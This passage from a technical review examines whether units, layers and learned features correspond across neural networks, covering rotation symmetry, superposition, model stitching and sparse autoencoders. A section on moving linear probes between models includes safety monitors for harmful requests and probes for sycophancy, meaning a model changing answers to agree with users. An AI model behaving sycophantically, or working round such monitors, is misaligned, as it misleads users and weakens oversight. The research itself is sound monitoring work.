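This makes it harder to interpret the early peak in matching MLP neurons that Dravid and colleagues found in Pythia-410M, around step 1,000. Their control shuffled the text but did not rotate the neurons, so some of the peak could come from broad patterns that the copies shared for a while, rather than from individual neurons that later lost their counterparts.

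### Language compared with vision and hearing

Networks that process images or sounds appear to have more strongly privileged axes than language models do. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; full study published in 2026) found that the axes of sensory networks recur across architectures and learning objectives. Axes also recur between people's brains, and between a brain and a network that process the same sense. The native axes also needed fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage. De Varda and colleagues, who took their matching method from the full study, report that the native basis is much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and sensory cortex than in language models.

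De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may force a model to reuse the same units more. A single vector has to encode word endings, grammar, meaning and discourse, and giving each its own axis might use up too much of the space. They leave open whether this is true of language in general or only of current language models.

The kind of unit could also explain the difference. Convolutional networks usually apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, but the residual stream, which De Varda and colleagues measured, has no such function acting on its coordinates. A rotation test on the MLP neurons of the same 12 models, scored against the same targets, would help separate the two explanations. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a rotated baseline when they looked for universal neurons in GPT-2, but they did not search for the best rotation, so their results don't show how close MLP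 neurons come to the ceiling.

Some evidence suggests that image networks benefit from particular axes, whereas the rotated language models of Elhage and colleagues performed no worse. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. Those that matched were more accurate, particularly when the constraint applied to a deep layer. However, their soft matching score responds to the overall arrangement of the pictures as well as to the axes, so a network trained to avoid a good set of axes may also have ended up with a worse arrangement.

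### How to read a difference of 0.02

If each of the 12 model pairs were equally likely to go either way, all of them would agree in direction about once in 2,000 trials. The pairs aren't independent, because Pythia is in every one, but the brain and feature tests support the same conclusion, so the agreement is still strong evidence against purely arbitrary axes. The agreement doesn't show that the effect is large. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of a unit's variance, and one of 0.25 to about 6%.

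An average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. Every unit might match 0.021 better than a random axis, or 5% of the units might match 0.42 better and the rest no better. In the second case, a small set of units would be worth describing, and the main problem would be finding them. De Varda and colleagues do not report scores for single units, so it is unclear whether close matches are confined to a minority of residual-stream units, as they are among MLP neurons.

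Averaging over the tokens of a sentence adds another uncertainty, because it gives more weight to whatever stays constant within the sentence. Suppose that, for one unit in each of two models, half the variance comes from a response to particular words and half from a response to the topic. If the units share only the word response, their correlation is 0.5 token by token. Averaging over a 15-token sentence cuts the variance from the word response to a fifteenth but leaves the variance from the topic response unchanged, so the correlation drops to about 0.06. If the units shared only the topic response instead, averaging would raise the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.94.

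Units that respond to a comma or a verb ending could therefore match well across models but barely affect these scores. De Varda and colleagues also left out some tokens because the first token of a sentence, and often a final punctuation mark or special token, had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which inflated the results. Their scores describe how units respond to typical sentences, whereas Wu and colleagues correlated units word by word in 2020.

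Both studies included the two smaller GPT-2 models, and both found that individual units correspond poorly even though whole layers have much in common. Still, the small margin over random axes shows that a residual-stream unit is slightly more likely to recur than a random direction, at least in models that predict the next word. BERT and XLNet, which learn from context on both sides, have not been tested in the same way.

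## Why layers can agree when their neurons do not

Training optimizes a language model's predictions, not the arrangement of its units. Many different sets of units can produce the same predictions, but models with identical predictions must have much in common at the last layer.

### Identical predictions fix the last layer up to a linear map

Most language models turn their last layer into probabilities in the same way. The layer produces a vector *f*(*x*) for the text *x*, and the model stores another vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y* in its vocabulary. The probability of a token depends on the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results):

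*P*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved, if two models of equal width give the same probabilities for every text, then an invertible linear map turns one model's last layer into the other's. The proof is short:

1. Take two tokens *a* and *b* and divide their probabilities. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)).
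2. Both models give the same ratio, so *f*₁(*x*)·(*g*₁(*a*) − *g*₁(*b*)) = *f*₂(*x*)·(*g*₂(*a*) − *g*₂(*b*)) for every text *x*.
3. If the layers have *M* units, repeat this for *M* pairs of tokens. Put the differences between token vectors into the rows of two square matrices, *L*₁ and *L*₂. Then *L*₁*f*₁(*x*) = *L*₂*f*₂(*x*).
4. If both matrices are invertible, *f*₁(*x*) = *L*₁⁻¹*L*₂*f*₂(*x*). The matrices don't depend on *x*, so one linear map works for all texts.

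The last step needs a *diversity condition*, which requires the token vectors to differ from one another in *M* independent directions. This takes at least *M* + 1 tokens. Language models meet the condition easily. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 units and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

The same formula shows why the units can differ. If we multiply every *f*(*x*) by any invertible matrix *A*, and every *g*(*y*) by the inverse of *A*'s transpose, all the dot products and predictions stay the same, but each unit becomes a mixture of the old ones. Because *A* can stretch some directions more than others, the theorem guarantees a perfect score only for plain CCA, not for CKA.

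Roeder and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-2, using SVCCA and about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers. This is a loose test, because the models differ in width and don't make identical predictions. The result also seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that upper layers differ most between architectures. But the GPT-2 models all predict the next word from the same vocabulary, whereas GPT and BERT are trained on different tasks, and the theorem gives no reason to expect their last layers to agree.

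### Nearly identical predictions may not be enough

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close while their last layers still differ in ways that no linear map can align. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Training on a model's output in effect minimises this divergence.

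For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, and a layer with two units places each text in the direction of the token that should follow it.

| Next token | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "dog" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| "car" | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "bus" | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

If the token vectors have length 10, both models give "cat" a probability of 0.9999 when "cat" should come next, and they differ only on the alternatives. Model 1 gives "dog" a probability of about 0.00005 and "car" about 0.000000002, while model 2 swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0005, but no linear map turns one layout into the other. In model 1, "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions. A linear map would keep them opposite, but they are not opposite in model 2.

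Lengthening the token vectors makes the models even more confident and the divergence smaller, but does not change the layouts. In a simulation of this kind by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

They also found such rearrangements in image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers. In one training run, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another, between those for cars and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. Their predictions were not nearly identical, since their KL divergence was about 1.1, and two dimensions leave unusually little room for the clusters. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

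The problem could matter for language models because only a few tokens are plausible at most points in a text, and tens of thousands have probabilities near zero. A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that the last layers must be similar if the models' *logits* are close. Logits are the dot products before the model turns them into probabilities, so a gap between one chance in a thousand and one in a billion counts heavily. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if no probability falls below some floor *τ*:

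(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log *τ*)² / *τ*) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, *τ* can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful in practice.

These results cover only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. The agreement that researchers measure in middle layers therefore needs another explanation, such as the shared input or the common structure of the world that Huh and colleagues propose.

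### Rotating the residual stream changes nothing

Inside a transformer, the units of the residual stream have a similar freedom. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a transformer gives the same output after any rotation *Q* of its residual stream, provided the weights change to match:

- The embedding, which supplies the starting vectors, becomes *W*_embed *Q*.
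- Each matrix that reads from the stream becomes *Q*ᵀ*W*_in, which undoes the rotation before attention or the MLP does anything else.
- Each matrix that writes to the stream becomes *W*_out *Q*, so that the new vector has the same rotated axes as the one it joins.
- The final matrix, which produces the logits, becomes *Q*ᵀ*W*_head.

For example, suppose the stream has two units with the values (3, 1), and an MLP neuron reads them with the weights (1, 2). Its input is 3 + 2 = 5. If we rotate both by 45 degrees, the values become (2.83, −1.41) and the weights become (2.12, 0.71). The input is still 6 − 1 = 5.

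Normalisation complicates this. Between blocks, many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so rotating before or after this division gives the same result. RMSNorm often multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor too, but the next matrix can absorb these factors. GPT-2 and many other models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the direction in which all the coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves the output unchanged, and then rotate.

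They used this freedom to compress models by rotating the axes onto the directions of greatest variance and deleting the least important ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B, which kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples in the prompt. The symmetry also extends to models of different widths. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* describes how to spread a residual stream over more coordinates than it originally had, again without changing what the model computes.

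Every block adds to the same residual stream, so any rotation of the stream must be the same in every layer. A different rotation in each model would therefore produce the pattern found in 2020, with high neuron-level scores within models and low ones between them.

### MLP neurons can change places but not mix

The freedom ends at the MLP's nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have inputs 2 and −1, and the function sets negative numbers to zero, the result is (2, 0). If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees first, they become (0.71, −2.12), and the function turns them into (0.71, 0). Rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5), so the next matrix can't recover the original result by undoing the rotation.

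Roeder and colleagues note that swapping two hidden neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Such reordering doesn't lower matching scores, because researchers who look for matching neurons already search over all positions. The architecture therefore explains why residual-stream units can fail to match, but not why most MLP neurons fail to match.

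### How training favours some axes

De Varda and colleagues found that the units of trained models match slightly better than random axes do. If every rotation of the residual stream worked equally well, the units should match no better than random axes, so something in training must favour the existing axes.

Plain gradient descent is an unlikely cause. It moves the weights down the slope of the loss, and if the weights rotate, so does the slope. Two runs from rotated copies of the same starting point would stay rotated copies of each other. Adam doesn't have this property because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. On the first step this leaves only the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by the same amount.

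Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign, gradient descent steps along (3, 1), while Adam steps along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and Adam steps along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. The choice of axes therefore changes the direction in which Adam moves the same model on the same data.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that Adam is unaffected only by rotations that reorder the axes or flip their signs. In one test, Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, so they computed the same function at the start. The copies stayed together under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. The test rotated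 coordinates inside heads, but the same argument applies to the residual stream.

For the residual stream, the best evidence comes from changing the optimiser. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that scales its steps along rotated axes. Models trained this way had almost none of the extreme coordinates that ordinary Adam produces. Caples and Neuhaus had found no special axes in a model trained without Adam. *S2D* (2026) cites an experiment in which excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed much lower under stochastic gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues ruled out two other possible causes, layer normalisation and rounding errors.

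Adam also seems to train transformers better on the original axes of their weight space. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) found that randomly rotating that space made Adam's results worse.

Adam is therefore a well-supported cause of extreme coordinates within a model, but only a plausible cause of the small agreement between models. Adam treats all axes alike, so it could push a feature towards some axis in each model without determining which one. A search over all units would still find the match, but only if both models had aligned the same feature with an axis. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the rotation experiment on pairs of models trained without Adam, which de Varda and colleagues did not do.

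### Superposition

MLP neurons have special axes whatever the optimiser, yet most of them lack a close counterpart even in a copy of the same model. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A feature here is a property of the text, such as "inside a quotation" or "about chemistry". The network can store these features as overlapping directions, each spread over several neurons. The overlap causes some interference, but this does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Most neurons are then *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things.

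There are many ways to pack the same features into the same number of neurons. Suppose a neuron in one model responds equally to quotations, chemistry, dates and French, while the most similar neuron in another model responds to quotations, football, recipes and verbs. If the features vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between the neurons is only 1/4, because they share one feature in four.

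The layers as a whole can still agree. If the feature directions are nearly at right angles, the distance between two texts depends mainly on which features they differ in, not on how each model spreads those features across neurons. So two models that represent the same features with the same strengths would have nearly the same table of distances.

### A model of which neurons recur

Dravid and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model to explain why the number of matching neurons grows more slowly than the network. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each helps reduce the network's error. In their model, the importance of the feature at rank *r* is proportional to *r*^(−*β*), with *β* above 1.

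Each feature also has an *isolation score*, *s*ᵣ. The score is the variance from the feature divided by the variance from everything else, in the neuron that represents the feature most clearly. If two models each have such a neuron with score *s*, and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is *s*/(1 + *s*). A score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 9 gives 0.9.

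A network of *N* neurons then has to choose the scores that

maximise Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ *κN*

where *w*ᵣ is the feature's importance and *κ* is a constant. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since making a blurred feature clearer helps more than polishing one that is already clear. The limit says that the total amount of isolation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The solution follows in four steps:

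1. At the best allocation, shifting a little isolation from one feature to another gains nothing. The marginal benefit, *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ), must therefore be equal for all features with a score above 0.
2. Since *w*ᵣ falls as *r*^(−*β*), this gives *s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^*β* − 1 up to a cutoff rank *r*₀. Less important features have a score of 0 and remain fully mixed.
3. For large networks, the scores add up to about *r*₀^*β*/(*β* − 1). This has to equal *κN*, so *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/*β*).
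4. A feature produces a match if its score exceeds a threshold *τ*. That holds up to rank *r*₀/(1 + *τ*)^(1/*β*), a fixed fraction of *r*₀, so the number of matches also grows as *N*^(1/*β*).

The table shows the scores for *β* = 2 in a small network with a cutoff of 10 and a larger one with a cutoff of 20.

| Rank of feature | Relative importance | Score, cutoff 10 | Score, cutoff 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
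| 1 | 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, five features produce matches in the small network and ten in the larger one. Doubling the matches takes about 4.5 times as many neurons here, and the factor approaches 4 as networks grow. Larger networks therefore have more matches, though these make up a smaller share of their neurons, and the features that already matched become cleaner.

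The measured exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent of 0.6 implies that *β* is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, but nobody has measured *β* independently, so the fit to the power law is a weak test. The prediction that matched neurons become more selective is a better test. Dravid and colleagues found such an increase, although selection may account for part of it.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

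- Networks have more features than neurons at every size.
- Importance follows a power law, with the same *β* for small and large networks.
- Separately trained models have the same features in the same order of importance.
- The budget for isolation grows in proportion to *N*.
- Whatever else a neuron responds to is specific to one model.
- Training finds the best allocation. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived this from how gradient-based training works.

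The model also doesn't quite describe what they counted. It sets a threshold for how cleanly a neuron must represent a feature, whereas their search accepted any two neurons that were each other's best match, however weak the correlation.

### The argument that hard tasks force neurons to agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue almost the opposite. They reason that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so two networks that solve a hard task without waste should match down to single neurons. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if a linear map (plus a constant) turns one into the other, and *strongly aligned* if individual neurons match, apart from their order and scale.

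Their first theorem shows that weak alignment in two successive layers forces strong alignment in the earlier one. Suppose a neuron in network A has the input *x* − 2 and one in network B has the input *x* − 3. These inputs are weakly aligned, because subtracting 1 turns the first into the second. But if the nonlinear function sets negative values to zero, A's neuron starts to respond at *x* = 2 and B's at *x* = 3. No linear map can move the bend where a neuron starts to respond, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned unless both neurons bend at the same point. With many neurons, each bend that affects the next layer must have a counterpart in the other network.

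This applies only to neurons that the task uses. A neuron whose input is never negative has no bend, and a neuron with no outgoing weights has no effect. If *d* is the number of neurons in the layer and *m* is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that design can reach the same loss, then

share of neurons that match ≥ *m*/*d*

For example, if a layer has 3,000 neurons and the task needs at least 2,400 of them, 80% or more must match.

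The second theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned only at the last layer, rather than at every layer. The agreement then passes backwards one layer at a time, which Yamins and Nayebi call *zippering*. Together with the result of Roeder and colleagues, this suggests how identical predictions could lead to matching neurons. Identical predictions align the last layers, and zippering aligns the neurons below them.

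The route depends on strong conditions:

- The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The proofs cover two such functions, ReLU and softplus. Yamins and Nayebi expect the results to extend to GELU, which GPT-2 uses.
- Each layer is *minimal*, with no redundant neurons.
- The weights do not belong to a small set of exceptions. Weights drawn at random would almost never fall in it, but training doesn't draw weights at random.
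- For networks that agree only approximately, the error at the last layer is small. The bound on this error can grow with every layer it passes. If it doubled at each of ten layers, it would be about 1,000 times larger at the bottom, and Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the real factors.

The last condition can fail even for models with nearly identical predictions. Nielsen and colleagues showed that such models can have very different last layers, in which case zippering cannot start.

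For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi conclude that MLP neurons and attention heads should match but that residual-stream units need not. This agrees with the rotation argument. It also means low scores for residual-stream units, such as those in the 2020 study, are not evidence against their theory.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Superposition doesn't by itself contradict the theory of Yamins and Nayebi. A minimal network, meaning one without redundant neurons, could still have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features. But every other minimal solution would have to mix the same features in the same way, because the bends must coincide. Dravid and colleagues assume instead that each network mixes features in its own way.

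The measurements so far fit the capacity model better. Among Pythia models that differed only in random seed, the share of matching neurons fell as the models got larger, to 5.3% in the largest, even though larger models predict text better. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high in real networks and that it varies with performance rather than with the number of parameters. If their conditions held in these models, *m*/*d* could be at most about 5% in the largest.

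This suggests that the theorems don't describe current language models well. It doesn't refute them, because copies of Pythia may not satisfy their conditions. The last layers may not be close enough, or the networks may contain many redundant neurons. Yamins and Nayebi cite similar evidence from image networks. In a 2025 study, copies of a network were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinear function but much less so after it. If their neurons had matched exactly, with the same sign, the copies would have stayed aligned.

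Training narrower networks could distinguish the accounts. Yamins and Nayebi mention retraining networks with fewer neurons per layer as a way to estimate *m*. Their theory predicts that almost all neurons will match between copies at the narrowest width that still reaches the original loss, provided the other conditions hold. In the capacity model, the share of matching neurons is proportional to *N*^(1/*β* − 1). With *β* at about 1.7, cutting the number of neurons to a quarter would raise the share only from 5.3% to roughly 9%.

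## Translating between models with learned maps and features

If layers in two models hold the same information in different coordinates, a simple map should translate one layer's vectors into a form the other model can use. Similarity scores can't test this because they only compare recorded vectors. Researchers instead train something that connects the two models, such as a map between their layers or a shared dictionary of features, and check how well it works.

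### Joining the halves of two networks

*Model stitching* feeds the early layers of one network into the later layers of another. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general way of comparing networks:

1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze their weights.
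2. Cut both at a chosen layer, and keep the bottom of A and the top of B.
3. Put a small map *s* between the halves, and train only this map on B's task.
4. Subtract B's own error from the error of the joined network.

The result is the *stitching penalty*:

penalty = minₛ error(B_top ∘ *s* ∘ A_bottom) − error(B)

A penalty near zero means that B's later layers work almost as well with A's vectors as with B's own. A low penalty requires matching units only if *s* is limited to reordering them. If *s* can be any linear map, a rotated copy of B has a penalty of zero even if none of its units match B's. Bansal and colleagues mainly used linear maps, so their results compare whole layers rather than individual units.

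They could join image networks with different starting weights at any layer, adding at most about 3 percentage points of error. The figure was 5 points when one network had learned its features from labelled pictures and the other from unlabelled ones. In one such comparison, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, although the added error never exceeded 3 points. The two measures can disagree partly because CKA counts all the variance in a layer, while the added error depends only on what B's later layers use. For example, adding 1,000 random coordinates to a layer lowers its CKA, but a stitch can discard them.

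Bansal and colleagues also trained networks on poorer labels, such as "animal" or "object" instead of ten specific classes. The first half of such a network could replace the first half of a normal one with little loss in performance, but the later layers were less interchangeable. As a control, they stitched in the bottom layers of an untrained network. Performance fell sharply, especially when the cut was near the output, so the map was not simply learning the task by itself.

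In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used linear maps (plus a constant) to join small and large language models of the same family. They trained each map to reproduce the other model's vectors, not to improve predictions. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

| Small and large model | Layers joined | Small alone | Large alone | Small bottom, large top | Large bottom, small top |
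|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3 and 4 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 and 10 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 20 and 33 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The joined models' loss was 8% to 39% higher than that of the model that supplied the top half. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the rise from 3.14 to 3.99 in the Pythia pair multiplies perplexity by about 2.3, though Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the original performance. All six joined models predict text worse than either model they came from, but one is only slightly worse than the smaller model. A linear map evidently carries over much, but not all, of what the later layers need.

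Where the models are joined matters too. *KLAS* (2026) joined Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B, choosing the layers by how similar their next-token predictions were. The hybrids did slightly better at question answering than similar-sized hybrids whose layers were chosen by layer count, scoring 0.014 and 0.017 higher on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with reference answers.

A low penalty doesn't show that two models compute in the same way, because B's later layers may depend on information that A's later layers don't use. More flexible maps make the problem worse. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), small neural networks generally stitched vision models together better than linear maps did. The paper suggests that a joined model may benefit from a mismatch between its halves, because it can combine information that neither model has alone. If so, good performance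 could partly reflect a difference between the models.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

A map between layers can also carry a single direction from one model to another. A *linear probe* is a classifier that computes a score *w*·*h* from a layer's vector *h*, for example to detect harmful requests. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change what the model writes, for example to make it answer in French.

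The two need different formulas, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. If a matrix *M* turns B's vectors into A's, then a probe *w* for A gives

*w*·*h*_A ≈ *w*·(*Mh*_B) = (*M*ᵀ*w*)·*h*_B

so the probe for B is *M*ᵀ*w*, leaving aside constants. A steering vector instead goes through a map fitted in the other direction, from A to B. If the map is a rotation, both formulas give the same result.

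Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 residual-stream units, so a probe for one can run on the other without any map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried this with probes for trivia questions. They measured the *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The AUROC was 96.6% within one model but 48.0% across the two, about the same as guessing. They then described each text by the angles between its vectors and those of 300 reference texts. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change these angles. Probes trained on these descriptions scored 94.0% across models, so both models held the information, but in different units.

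A probe can transfer without a learned map between models that descend from the same weights. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied the probes unchanged to chat and reasoning models derived from those base models. On a test whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 15 to 20 points higher than that of a classifier given only the text. On a second test, the margin was 3 to 20 points, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, which shows that they had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm.

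Translating between unrelated models requires a map, but the map can be simple. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used the best rotation between two layers, fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. They tested 30 ordered pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, using layers 60% of the way up each network. Their probes used the difference between the average vectors of two classes. A probe for unsafe prompts scored 0.97 when moved to another model, compared with 0.98 for one trained on that model. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether statements are true, a moved probe scored 0.82 and one trained on the target model scored 0.87.

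Transfer was worse when the label depended on the model's behaviour. Probes for sycophancy (here, a model changing its answer to agree with the user) scored 0.71 after being moved, while the target model's own probes scored 0.78. Part of the drop occurred because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so the labels differed between them. This fits the small gain Usama and Chang found when they moved a probe for correct answers, since whether an answer is correct also depends on the model.

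More flexible maps, including regression and small neural networks, fitted the 600 sentences better than rotation but moved probes less well. The average cosine between translated and real vectors was 0.60 for rotation and 0.66 to 0.71 for the more flexible maps. The typical AUROC of the moved probes was 0.88 for rotation and 0.81 to 0.85 for the others. Alpman and Altun attribute this to directions with little variance. A map that minimises average error shrinks these directions because they contribute little to that error, but a probe may rely on them.

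Several rather different directions in a layer can evidently predict the same label, so a successful transfer doesn't establish that both models use the same direction. For a set of mathematics problems, the moved probe kept about 95% of its above-chance score, but its cosine with the target model's own probe was only 0.13. The two probes still have something in common, since unrelated directions in layers of this width would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

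Steering is a stricter test because the target's later layers have to respond to the new direction. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between the vectors that two models use to score output tokens. They used the map to transfer steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, and in most cases the effects followed similar trends to the originals.

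Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language of a model's answer and moved them from one of the two Gemma models to the other. The moved vectors worked as well as the target model's own vectors for some languages but barely worked for others. They tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

Another safeguard is to fit the map on some concepts and test it on others, since it could otherwise learn a separate match for each concept. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this with a rotation and compares that rotation with one fitted to shuffled pairs.

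### Translating embeddings without paired texts

All these maps learn from the same texts run through both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did without such pairs. They worked with embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text and are widely used for search. For each pair of models, they took a million passages for one and a different million for the other, then trained a translator, vec2vec, to meet three main conditions:

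- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- The similarities between texts should survive the translation.

In one pair of models, dropping either the second or the third condition cut the share of correct translations from 91% to zero. A translation counts as correct if the real vector closest to it, among those for 8,192 texts, comes from the same text.

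On text like its training data, vec2vec was correct 82% to 100% of the time across all pairs of text-only models. Pairs among GTE, E5 and Stella are a weak test of vec2vec because all three models started from BERT, and comparing their vectors without translation already identified the right text at least 99% of the time. The other pairs are a better test because their accuracy was zero without translation and 82% to 100% with vec2vec.

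Average cosine similarity would have hidden this difference. When Jha and colleagues translated vectors from Granite to GTE by another method, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the correct ones, but none matched the right text. With vec2vec the similarity was only slightly higher, at 0.87, but 95% of the matches were correct.

The method has limits. On medical records, which are unlike its training text, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for models with different origins. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text. For one pair of models, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the first model but 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

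When a translator trained without matched pairs of vectors works, it is better evidence of a shared arrangement than a map trained on pairs, because it can use only the shapes of the two clouds of vectors. But embedding models are trained to put texts with similar meanings close together, so the result may not hold for the middle layers of a model that predicts words.

### Do learned features recur when neurons do not?

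If superposition is the reason most neurons lack a counterpart, two models could still have the same features, packed into their neurons in different ways. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that tries to unpack them. It rewrites a layer's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant vector, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *z*ᵢ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers can match features from two dictionaries for the same layer by the cosines between their directions. Directions from different models lie in different spaces, so researchers match features across models by how closely their activations correlate on the same text.

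In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one model with its most correlated feature in another. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They then compared the two sets of feature directions with SVCCA, treating each pair as a row, much as other studies do with words.

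For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairing gave nearly zero. The first layer failed the test in every model, and early and late layers scored lower than middle ones. These results show that matched features are arranged in related ways, but not that most features recur, since the filtering kept the pairs most likely to agree.

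### The instability of the dictionaries

Before concluding that two models have different features, researchers need to know how often a feature recurs when they train a second sparse autoencoder on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They matched features one-to-one between autoencoders, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. An autoencoder uses one set of directions to detect features and another to rebuild the vector, so they repeated the matching for each set. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

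Only 42% of 32,768 features were shared between dictionaries in Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to "the" and similar words in legal language, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match had a cosine similarity of only 0.27. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than the one Paulo and Belrose mainly used.

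This instability limits the agreement we can measure between models. If two dictionaries for one model share 42% of their features, then two identical models would also appear to share 42%. A result of 21% for two different models would therefore be half of the maximum. This comparison is fair only if both figures come from the same matching rule and similar dictionaries.

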